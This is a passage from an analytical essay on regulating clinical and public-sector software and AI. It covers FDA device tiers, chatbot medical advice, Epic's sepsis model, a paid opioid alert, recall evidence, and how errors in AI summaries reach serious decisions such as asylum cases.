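| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's clean score on preventive care slightly overstates its compliance. In four of those conversations, it began to give forbidden advice, then replaced the text with a refusal. Weissman told Penn LDI that in the published version, the researchers also showed the models examples of acceptable answers, and the models still gave device-like advice.

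The study is small and both models are now old. Current models may follow such an instruction much more reliably, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. But a model that followed the instruction perfectly would be less helpful to a frightened bystander. When someone has stopped breathing after an overdose, the useful answer is to give naloxone and call an ambulance, and the instruction forbade that kind of directive.

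Crossing the legal line did not always mean giving bad advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems too generous, because their table also lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, an acute stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin could be dangerous for a stroke patient with a bleed. Still, the study measured whether the models stayed within a legal category, not whether their advice would harm patients.

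The dispute has since moved to consumer products. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions using medical records that users upload. OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The decision support exemption doesn't apply to such a product, because criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals, so whether it escapes review depends heavily on OpenAI's statement of intended use.

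In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the statement isn't enough. The FDA may infer a maker's intent from any relevant source, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their symptoms. If it doesn't build in safeguards against diagnosis, Martin and Peile say, the FDA should treat their absence as part of the design and regulate the product as a device.

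Their argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI built for health questions and connected to users' own records. It is weaker for general chatbots, because people also type their symptoms into search engines, and if foreseeable medical use were enough to make a product a device, a search engine would seem to be one too. The line might have to depend on how far a product tailors its answer to one person's case, which the present definition doesn't mention.

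The FDA has not settled this. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Katten, a law firm, the paper proposes rating these devices by the clinical significance of what they do and by their autonomy. Makers would show that a device is competent in benchmark tests and then in clinical use, a little as doctors do in training. This resembles a suggestion from Weissman and colleagues that regulators might authorise a chatbot for general decision support instead of for one condition at a time.

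Such a scheme would still apply only to devices. The business lobby behind the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part rating but wants the FDA to confirm that tools outside the legal definition stay outside. MedTech Dive reported that consumer tools were proliferating while no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The agency received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy in early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

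### A sepsis alert that nobody reviewed

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scored each patient's risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without any FDA review. Under the current guidance this kind of alarm is plainly a device, but in 2018 the agency had not yet finalised its reading of the exemption.

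Researchers published the first of several outside tests of Epic's model in a medical journal in 2021, three years after its release. These tests found that the model was poor at telling which patients would develop sepsis. The usual measure is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5. Results for Epic's model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

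One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may have partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original in all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with between 7% and 14% for the original.

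So the product got much better without the FDA's help, though most warnings were still false alarms. The model also performed quite differently from place to place. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold might miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The researchers did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

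The improvement also didn't reach everyone. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, four years after the first outside test, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. FDA review might not have caught every flaw, but if the agency had treated the original as a device, Epic would have had to show it some evidence of performance before hundreds of hospitals switched the model on. The agency could also have pressed for a correction or recall.

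### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, another maker of health records software, gave its product to doctors for free and made money from advertising. From 2013 it also sought and took about $1 million from a drug company, later identified as Purdue Pharma, to create an alert about pain treatment. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) describes how Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert. It listed extended-release opioids alongside exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy and non-opioid painkillers as if all were equally good choices for chronic pain, which clinical guidelines did not support.

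The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019 and led to tens of thousands of extra opioid prescriptions. In January 2020 the company admitted to a criminal conspiracy and a kickback, and agreed to pay about $145 million to settle with the Justice Department.

An accurate description of the alert's sources should have made it fail criterion 2 or 4, because its advice departed from accepted guidelines and the doctors didn't know who had paid for it. Without that information, the alert looks like a good candidate for the exemption, since it analyzed no scans or signals, addressed doctors, wasn't urgent, and offered a list of options. A company that hides a bribe from its customers is unlikely to disclose it in a self-assessment. Prosecutors eventually used the law on kickbacks, after the harm had happened.

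Doctors didn't stop it partly because no single doctor saw enough cases to notice the pattern. If there were fewer than 100,000 extra prescriptions, then fewer than one alert in 2,300 led to one. An exemption based on assessing one recommendation at a time misses harm caused by a slight push repeated across a whole country.

It's unclear how common such schemes are. The settlement refers to other companies that paid to influence alerts. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* counts six health record companies that settled with the Justice Department for $379.8 million in total. Five of the cases involved alleged kickbacks, but most of those concerned payments to promote the record software, and only one concerned opioid prescribing.

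### The case for a narrower scope

Many people in the industry and some regulators think the FDA should oversee less of this software. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated, agree the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software.

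Their best argument is that the 2022 guidance encouraged artificial choice. A maker whose software had found the one suitable treatment had a reason to add worse ones, so that it could present a list and avoid regulation. This makes the software less useful and doesn't make the doctor any more independent. The cases above support the argument. Practice Fusion's alert did harm by listing a bad option next to good ones. Epic's score was often wrong, and a longer list wouldn't have fixed that.

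The argument from access is more mixed. Chatbots can give sound advice to people with no doctor nearby, who would lose that help if rules made companies block such answers. Epic's model also reached hospitals quickly, and the company replaced it four years later with a much better one. But the original model sometimes did no better than chance, so getting it quickly did little for patients, and without outside researchers the hospitals might not have discovered the problem.

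The remaining argument is that clinicians can check the reasoning. Health Law Advisor gives this as the reason for the new tolerance of single recommendations, since the doctor must still decide whether the recommendation suits the patient. This works well for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, because a doctor can check the match against the guideline. The argument is much weaker for the three cases here. A consumer using a chatbot usually lacks the training to check its answer, and doctors who saw Practice Fusion's alert could not see the payment behind it.

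The sepsis alert is the most instructive of the three because only its formula was hidden from the person at the bedside. A nurse can examine a patient the model has flagged but can't tell from that patient whether the model misses half the cases on the ward, and the patients it misses never trigger an alert for anyone to check. Wong and colleagues needed thousands of sepsis cases to measure the miss rate. Even a clinician with plenty of time and no tendency to over-rely on software would not have had that data.

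Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups have told the FDA that makers should be responsible for the safety of devices that use generative AI, because makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups also want to avoid liability, but their view still seems to weaken the case for an exemption that rests on their members' ability to check the software.

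A narrower scope of review could still work if it matched the stakes more closely. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, wants to concentrate monitoring on AI devices that have unpredictable output and could seriously hurt patients, and to rely on ordinary safety processes for the rest. That would spare makers of guideline-matching software a lot of paperwork, while sepsis alarms would still be closely monitored. Before relying on an exempt tool that produces a score, each hospital should at least test it on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues advise for the sepsis model.

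## How much harm occurs in the low-risk classes

Lighter rules for the lower classes make sense if the products in them do less harm. That depends on whether one counts harm per product or in total, because the lower classes contain far more products.

### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose an organisation uses AI for a million low-stakes tasks a year, and one in 10,000 ends in serious harm. It also uses AI for a thousand high-stakes tasks a year, and one in 100 ends in equally serious harm. Each high-stakes task is 100 times as likely to end in serious harm, but the low-stakes tasks lead to 100 serious harms a year and the high-stakes tasks lead to 10.

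The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in "Sick individuals and sick populations" (1985) that many people at small risk can produce more cases of disease than a few people at high risk. As *Combating Disease Mongering* explains, he therefore argued that lowering everyone's risk a little could achieve more than treating only the people in most danger. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, found this pattern in a group they followed for 29 years. Most people who developed dementia had seemed to be at normal risk, and most of those at high risk did not develop it in that time.

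Rose also described what is now called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. This makes such measures unpopular, and *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that money and political attention therefore shift towards the high-risk group. Staff who check low-stakes work have the same problem. In the example, 9,999 of every 10,000 checks would prevent nothing serious, so it would be natural for staff to stop checking.

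Reviewers' time is still better spent on the high tier, where a random task is a hundred times as likely to end in serious harm. Reviewing every low-stakes task for a minute would take nearly 17,000 hours a year. But the low tier is well suited to measures that require almost no work per task, such as correcting a fault in the software. A correction that prevented a fifth of the harm there would prevent 20 serious harms, twice as many as perfect review of the high tier. Rose warned that such measures also expose everyone to their side effects, so a badly designed correction could do damage on the same scale.

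### What recalls show

Medical devices offer a rough check on whether real tiers look like this. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Only 21 of the devices went through premarket approval, the strict route meant for class III. Another 80 went through 510(k) clearance, the lighter route that most class II devices take, and 8 were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the FDA needed to reform its process.

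According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, 13 of the 80 were class III devices that had come through the lighter route despite their high-risk classification. Without those 13, the lighter route and the exemptions still account for two-thirds of the recalls.

However, far more devices go through the less strict review. The same review article reports that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA evaluated 13,199 class I and II submissions for 510(k) clearance and 217 original applications for premarket approval, a ratio of about 61 to one. Among the recalled devices the ratio was only about four to one, so the strictly reviewed devices seem to have had serious recalls at a higher rate.

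Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Devices with 510(k) clearance made up 97% of those recalled, but devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate and 7.3 times the high-risk recall rate. So the American classes sort individual devices by danger reasonably well, but most recalls still come from the lower classes.

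A class can also contain very different products. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* covers 48,376 devices with 510(k) clearance and finds that makers recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of the rest. Within plastic surgery, the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants, though there were only 41 implants.

The main evidence for AI comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which matched 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all with 510(k) clearance, to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events, and 43% of all 182 came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

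Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too fast. These companies might also sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, though they come from the FDA's own public records. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing. Their 903 devices probably include many of the same ones, so this support is only partly independent.

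Nearly all these devices took the same route, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI devices in lower classes are safer than those in higher ones. It does suggest that devices in the same tier differ a lot in risk, depending on what their makers tested before selling them.

Recall counts alone can't show that a class is too lenient, even with good denominators. A recall counts once whether it affects ten patients or a million. Recalls also happen only after someone notices a fault, and regulators and doctors probably watch class III devices more closely, which would inflate their recall counts. Software outside the device rules, like Epic's original sepsis alert, isn't counted at all.

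It is unclear whether stricter review would have helped. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen thought premarket approval might have revealed some of the risks sooner, but according to the systematic review, clinical studies may be too small to detect such malfunctions. A trial of 300 patients, for example, will usually miss a fault that injures one in 10,000.

### What happened when devices moved down a class

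A better test is to compare the same kind of device under a strict rule and a lenient one. The economist Parker Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, did this with device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class, using similar types that it had left alone as controls. These are the main estimates in the version of December 2025:

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
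| Innovation | Patents up about 140%, new devices up about 315% | Patents up about 60%, but uncertain |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | About 30% lower |
| Reported hospitalisations | About three more a year per device type | 61–71% lower than expected |

The benefits look substantial, especially for small companies with little experience of the FDA. The safety results are harder to read.

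Rogers's abstract says that severe adverse events did not increase, which is too confident for moves from class III to II. These device types had averaged one reported hospitalisation every four years, and the estimated rise was about three a year with all three sets of controls. The rise was statistically significant only with the preferred set. Rogers acknowledges a possible rise in the body of the paper. Part of it may reflect more devices in use, which Rogers couldn't adjust for because too few types could be linked to billing records. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described the adverse-event results in an earlier version as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". The data cover only 12 device types, too few to rule out either a serious problem or no problem.

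The apparent improvement after moves from class II to I may well be real, but its size is doubtful. Before the change, these types averaged 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, and the preferred estimate is a fall of 1.77 a year. Reports can't fall below zero, so the estimate must mean that they rose much less than they did for the controls. Reports rose overall because manufacturers' reports began to enter the FDA's database in 1996, the year of the first moves. But Rogers found that reports from other sources, which had no such jump, also fell, and that the deregulated types later had about half as many recalls as the controls, which suggests there was some real improvement.

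Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to legal liability. In the 1990s, a company whose device had FDA clearance could often use the clearance as a defence when an injured patient sued. When the FDA stopped requiring clearance, the company lost that defence and had more reason to make its product safe. In support, Rogers finds that large companies improved more than small ones, which can escape big claims through bankruptcy.

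The FDA moved more than 200 further device types from class II to class I in 2015. Most of these already had little protection from lawsuits, and Rogers finds no significant change in serious events or recalls. This result would be expected if the liability explanation is right, but also if the earlier improvement came partly from the change in reporting, since there was no similar reporting change in 2015.

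On either reading, the 2015 result supports lenient rules for some products. The FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 device types before sale, and no extra harm showed up. But it had chosen products with good records. In 1998, for example, it required that a device type have no reported deaths in recent years and that people understand well what made the device safe. Rogers also finds that older device types fared better after a move, and estimates that risk no longer rises after a move from class III to II once a type has been on the market for about 30 years, or 63 years for a move from II to I. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data, but it is plausible that lighter review is safer once people know how a product fails.

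Most AI tools don't meet that condition. Hospital beds had been in use for decades before the FDA relaxed its rules. An organisation that sorts tasks by stakes usually applies the light rule to its low tier from the first day. The organisation may also face few consequences for a mistake. If an AI-drafted letter wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never discover the error, let alone sue.

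### Watching many small risks cheaply

In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, the legal scholars Black and Baldwin (2012) studied how four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland handled sites they rated low-risk, such as dry cleaners and small waste depots. Black and Baldwin found that, in practice, "low risk" means "low priority".

Regulators have understandable reasons to neglect sites rated low-risk. Visiting a dry cleaner leaves an inspector less time for chemical plants, and studying in detail which dry cleaners are getting worse would use up the savings from rating them low. Budgets can also influence the ratings. An agency may label only as many risks "high" as it has staff to deal with, and its divisions may exaggerate their risks to get more money.

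Black and Baldwin give several reasons why this neglect is dangerous. A site can change its process between visits, or its managers can become careless. Small risks can also accumulate, as when thousands of farmers each let a little effluent into the same river. A regulator that rates each farm separately will rate them all low-risk, even though it would rate the practice of discharging effluent high-risk. An organisation that rates AI tasks one at a time can miss the combined risk in the same way.

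They also distinguish activities that could never do much harm, such as using AI to suggest names for meeting rooms, from those that are low-risk only because someone manages them well. Using AI to draft customer letters that staff must check is an example of the second kind, because it stops being low-risk if the staff stop checking.

Septic tanks show how a regulator might deal with a risk of the second kind. Ireland alone had more than 300,000, and most belonged to households that knew little about them and rarely gave them any thought. Regulators at a workshop quickly ruled out routine inspection because there were too many tanks. They preferred to sample the water in nearby streams and look more closely where it was polluted. They also favored a few random inspections, information for owners and better tank designs from manufacturers.

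Random inspection is cheap because nobody has to work out which sites deserve a visit, and it can deter carelessness if the regulator publicises it. Visits may not need to be frequent. Black and Baldwin cite research in which longer gaps between inspections had little or no effect on how well sites followed the rules. Complaints cost even less to collect, but they only reveal harm that people can see, such as a river turning purple, and are largely useless for pollution that seeps in from many places.

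This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Black and Baldwin relied on interviews, workshops and a survey of about 100 field officers to learn what officials thought would work. They did not measure whether rivers got cleaner.

### What a low tier still needs

Sampling should be easier for AI tasks than for septic tanks, because the output is usually on a computer. If 5% of a tool's outputs contain an error, checking 400 at random will normally give an estimate between 3% and 7%, whether the tier has ten thousand tasks or a million. At five minutes each, the checks take about 33 hours. The reviewers should draw the sample themselves, because staff who pick their own examples will tend to pick good ones.

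A sample of this size can measure common errors well but is likely to miss rare disasters. Even 1,000 random tasks would have only about a one in ten chance of including a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. To find rare harms, the organisation needs reports from the people affected, who have to know that AI was involved and where to complain. It also needs to trace some errors into the later decisions that rely on them, because the person who made the mistake may never see the damage.

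Someone then needs the authority and the budget to fix the tool or switch it off. Known faults can still go unresolved. In Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. If the department that saves money from the tool also had to pay for the tool's mistakes, it would have a reason to act sooner, much as Rogers thinks lawsuits gave device makers a reason to.

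Finally, the organisation should estimate the total harm in the low tier by counting how often it uses AI there and multiplying that by the rate and severity of the errors it finds. It should repeat the calculation when the tool changes or its use grows quickly. If the total is larger than in the high tier, the low tier needs a better tool or a stricter rule, even if every task in it still deserves its low rating.

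## How errors in routine tasks reach serious decisions

An organisation that adds up the harm from errors in its low tier will mostly count what is visible there, such as a bad summary that confuses someone for ten minutes or a misfiled form that takes a phone call to fix. But people also use these outputs later, sometimes in decisions that the same organisation rates as high-stakes. Errors in upstream tasks often spread beyond the tier where they occur, contrary to an assumption behind tiering.

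An error usually reaches a serious decision through a record, summary or ranking produced by a routine task. The output goes into a file, where it looks like any other entry, and the next reader can't see that a model wrote it or how doubtful it was. Someone making a serious decision then relies on it. Nobody checks it first, because the organisation rated the original task low-stakes and the decision-maker assumes the file is correct.

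A case from London followed most of this path. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. His doctors' practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents and suggests medical codes for them. Around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, a summary by Annie entered his record. It left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. It gave the sender as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

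The practice required a person to review every summary. Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), said the reviewer had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The false diagnosis then presumably put the man on the screening list. A nurse discovered the error only because he had a blood test booked for the next day.

The entry did little more than worry the man for an evening. It could have done far more harm if he had arrived at a hospital unconscious and a doctor had relied on it to treat him.

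Annie was registered in the UK as a Class I medical device, the lowest class, which also covers bandages. A clinician is supposed to review the output of tools in this class before anyone acts on it or files it. Noble called the incident a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee has the better argument, because the low rating depends on a careful review, and a busy reviewer may miss errors. Anima was already applying for the next class up, Class IIa. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, said most such tools in common use were in Class I and at least one other maker was rushing to move up.

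The first section's sum for expected harm needs one change to include this kind of damage. For an upstream task, *s*, the harm from an uncorrected error, should become

*s* + *q* × *d*

where *d* is the harm from getting a downstream decision wrong, and *q* is the chance that an uncorrected error in the task causes that. If several decisions rely on the output, each adds its own term.

Suppose an error in a summary does one unit of harm by itself, and 2% of uncorrected errors lead a doctor to choose a wrong treatment that does 500 units. Wrong treatments then add an average of 10 units of harm per uncorrected error, bringing the total to eleven times what the task's rating implies. But 98% of these errors cause no further harm, so staff who look into a few of them will probably conclude that the low rating was right.

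An upstream task can supply wrong facts about a case or determine whose case gets attention. A decision-maker who doubts a fact can check the source, but careful review can't help a case that never reaches a decision-maker.

### When AI supplies the facts

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count of such errors in AI-written medical notes, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of consultations, mostly mock appointments with a family doctor. In nearly all the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the transcripts into notes. Two doctors then compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers counted an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

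| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of those invented) | 286 (16.7% of those omitted) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | About 19 | About 64 |

The percentages look small because they are per sentence, and the average note had 29 sentences. There was roughly one major invention for every five notes and two major omissions for every three.

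Omissions accounted for over three-quarters of the major errors. Asgari and colleagues stress that an invented statement was more likely to be major than an omitted one, but there were far more omissions. Omissions are also harder to catch later. A doctor who reads that a patient has angina can ask the patient about it, but has no particular reason to ask about an allergy the note doesn't mention.

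Major inventions appeared most often in the plan, the section that tells colleagues and the patient what to do next. About 30% of all inventions were negations, in which the note contradicted something from the consultation, and someone who wasn't there can't tell which version is right.

These totals include failed experiments, so they don't measure the error rate of a product. In one failed experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes, 30% of all the major inventions in the study. One of the best set-ups produced two major inventions and no major omissions in 25 notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes software of this kind. The model dates from 2023, so current products may do much better. But the same model did very well or very badly depending on its instructions, so a hospital can't infer the quality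 of its notes from knowing which model wrote them.

Later work hasn't settled how often such errors hurt anyone. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk and colleagues. Only one study analysed the risk to patients, and only two tested a model on data from other institutions. Reported rates of invented content ranged so widely, from 1.47% to 61.6%, that the studies were probably not all measuring the same thing. Hospitals adopted AI tools for drafting visit notes before there was an agreed way to check the notes for safety problems. Taylor and other researchers at the University of California, Davis, piloted a standardised method in 2026.

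The effect of routine errors on serious decisions is easier to see in asylum cases, where a summary can feed almost directly into the decision. In Britain an official decides whether someone can stay, partly on the basis of an interview whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises these transcripts with a language model. The department ran two eight-week pilots in 2024, in which officials logged 334 cases with the tool and a comparison group logged 95 without it.

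Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Technical specialists had checked every summary before the officials saw them, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the users who answered a survey, 23% were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. A similar share of the decisions it sampled from each group passed its usual quality check. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that specialists have already vetted, but it doesn't show what an official would do with one of the faulty 9%, because no official in the pilot received one.

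In regular use, the department would have to decide whether to keep vetting the summaries. At the pilot's rates, 1,000 summaries would save about 380 hours and include about 90 faulty ones. To find those 90, someone would have to compare every summary with its transcript. The comparison group seems to have spent about 72 minutes per case on transcripts, so a full check could easily use up the 23 minutes saved per case. Without that check, the official deciding the case would have to notice the fault, which was hard in the pilot because the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

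The department responds that officials can't decide a case from the summary alone. It describes the tool as an aid for getting back into a case, and none of the 11 users it interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision. The first point is reasonable, and a summary may be fairly harmless for an official returning to a familiar interview. The interviews are weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. Officials with summaries must also be doing something differently to save 23 minutes. If they read less of the transcript, or read it faster, they rely on the summary for some of what they would otherwise have read.

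The tool may never reach that point. In a parliamentary answer of 24 March 2026, the minister Alex Norris still described it as something the department had piloted, and in another answer the government said it had not yet rolled the tool out operationally (both on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice for an event at the London university, officials don't tell applicants when they use these tools. If that remains the policy, applicants won't know there is a summary to ask about, even though they are best placed to spot a missing fact.

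### When software decides who gets attention

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used ranking tool through the records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital.

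The tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital prompted doctors to consider others in the upper part of the ranking. The tool didn't use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

Cost is a poor measure of need. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The tool therefore predicted lower costs for them and ranked them lower. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that a ranking without this gap would have raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

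An organisation could easily have put this task in a low tier. Predicting costs looks like accounting, and the programme only offers extra help, so nobody with a low score loses existing treatment. A test of the predictions would also have found them accurate and missed the harm, which came from what the hospital used them for.

Doctors could recommend sicker patients whom the tool had ranked too low, but the researchers found that this corrected only a little of the bias, far less than a better-designed ranking would have. As with Practice Fusion's opioid alert, a single doctor probably saw too few cases to notice the pattern. When the researchers worked with the tool's maker to predict a mix of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. In this case, changing the upstream task did far more good than the human check downstream.

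Routine tasks can also go wrong in this way without AI. In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched a hospital in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic records system from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. Doctors used it to order X-rays, follow-up appointments and other care, and chose a location for each order from a menu. If a doctor picked a location that didn't match the order, the system accepted the order as usual but sent it to a list that hospital staff couldn't see.

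The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) reports that by June 2021 the new health record system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. VA clinicians made 1,286 assessments and found 149 harmful events, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. These are counts of events, not patients, and "minor" includes delays that caused no injury.

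One of the major events involved a homeless patient at risk of suicide. A doctor had ordered a follow-up psychiatric appointment, but the order never arrived, so nobody scheduled it. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and a plan to use it, and was admitted to a psychiatric hospital. In a minor case, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment.

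This was ordinary software that followed fixed rules, so the case is not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes. It does show why missing work is so hard to notice. The doctor saw a confirmation, and the scheduling staff saw nothing, just as they would have if the doctor had ordered nothing. A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the launch, because patients had asked about scans nobody had booked. So people outside the process noticed the problem, and a patient who is confused or suicidal may not be able to speak up.

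Removing the danger took a long time even after staff knew about the queue. Cerner did not add a warning for doctors until February 2022, 16 months after the launch. In June 2022 the official in charge of the project told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but when the inspectors looked that morning, they found 522.

The VA's leaders argued that most of the 11,000 orders were for radiology and shouldn't count because they weren't really unfilled. The VA Office of Inspector General counted them because radiology staff had to deal with each one. Even without them, about 2,500 orders for other care didn't reach the right place at a single hospital.

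### Which upstream tasks EU law exempts

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for this kind of task, and it often points towards a lower tier. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and puts others in a high-risk tier, where makers must meet requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can enter that tier. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, policing, public benefits and asylum.

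Article 6(3) lets makers take a system with an Annex III use out of the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed categories or spotting duplicates.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a finished decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
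- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating documents.

The exemption is based on the idea that systems like these don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The maker judges whether its own system qualifies, and has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the maker and impose penalties. But the European Commission says that meeting one of the conditions is enough, with no separate assessment of whether the system could cause significant harm.

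As an exception, a system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or performance at work.

The Commission's draft guidelines close several loopholes. A maker can't lower a system's tier simply by requiring a person to review its output. Parts that work together to influence a decision count as one system, even if each would be exempt by itself, and this includes AI agents that coordinate their actions. A tool that sorts visa documents into folders can be exempt, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful", evidently because the Commission recognizes that choosing what someone looks at can influence what they decide.

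#### An asylum summary

The British Home Office isn't bound by the Act, but if an EU country adopted its summary tool, the tool would be high-risk by default, because helping officials examine asylum claims is an Annex III use. However, the draft guidelines give almost the same tool as an example of an exempt preparatory task. A system may transcribe interviews or "produce neutral summaries for the file" as long as it doesn't suggest outcomes or next steps. It loses the exemption if it adds elements that the applicant didn't mention, assesses credibility or connects the statements to the law.

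On this reading the tool would probably be exempt, even though specialists rejected 9% of its summaries. Invented statements probably wouldn't change that, although they add elements the applicant didn't mention, because the classification depends on what the maker intends the system to do, and no maker intends it to invent things. Omissions are even less of an obstacle to exemption. A summary that left out an applicant's account of being tortured would not add, assess or recommend anything. The draft bars exempt filing tools from omitting items, but it sets no such condition for summaries.

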